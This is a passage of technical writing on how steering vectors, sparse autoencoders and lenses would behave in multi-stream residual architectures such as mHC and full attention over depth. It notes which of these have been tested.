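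The effect of a steering vector v depends on where we add it. If we add v to every stream of an mHC model, mixing leaves it unchanged, because each row of H_res sums to 1. If we add v to only one of four streams, repeated mixing can spread it until each stream holds about v/4. With full attention over depth, adding v to a sublayer's input affects later layers only through that sublayer's output. To make v directly available to later layers, we would have to add it to a stored output, which would also change how much attention that output receives.

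These predictions about steering follow from the formulas. Peng and colleagues tested patching and ablation, but not steering vectors or sparse autoencoders. Training a sparse autoencoder would also require choosing whether to use one stream, all of them together or the vector that a sublayer reads. There is some evidence that lenses work on models with several streams, since the R-lens improved readouts in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is one such model.
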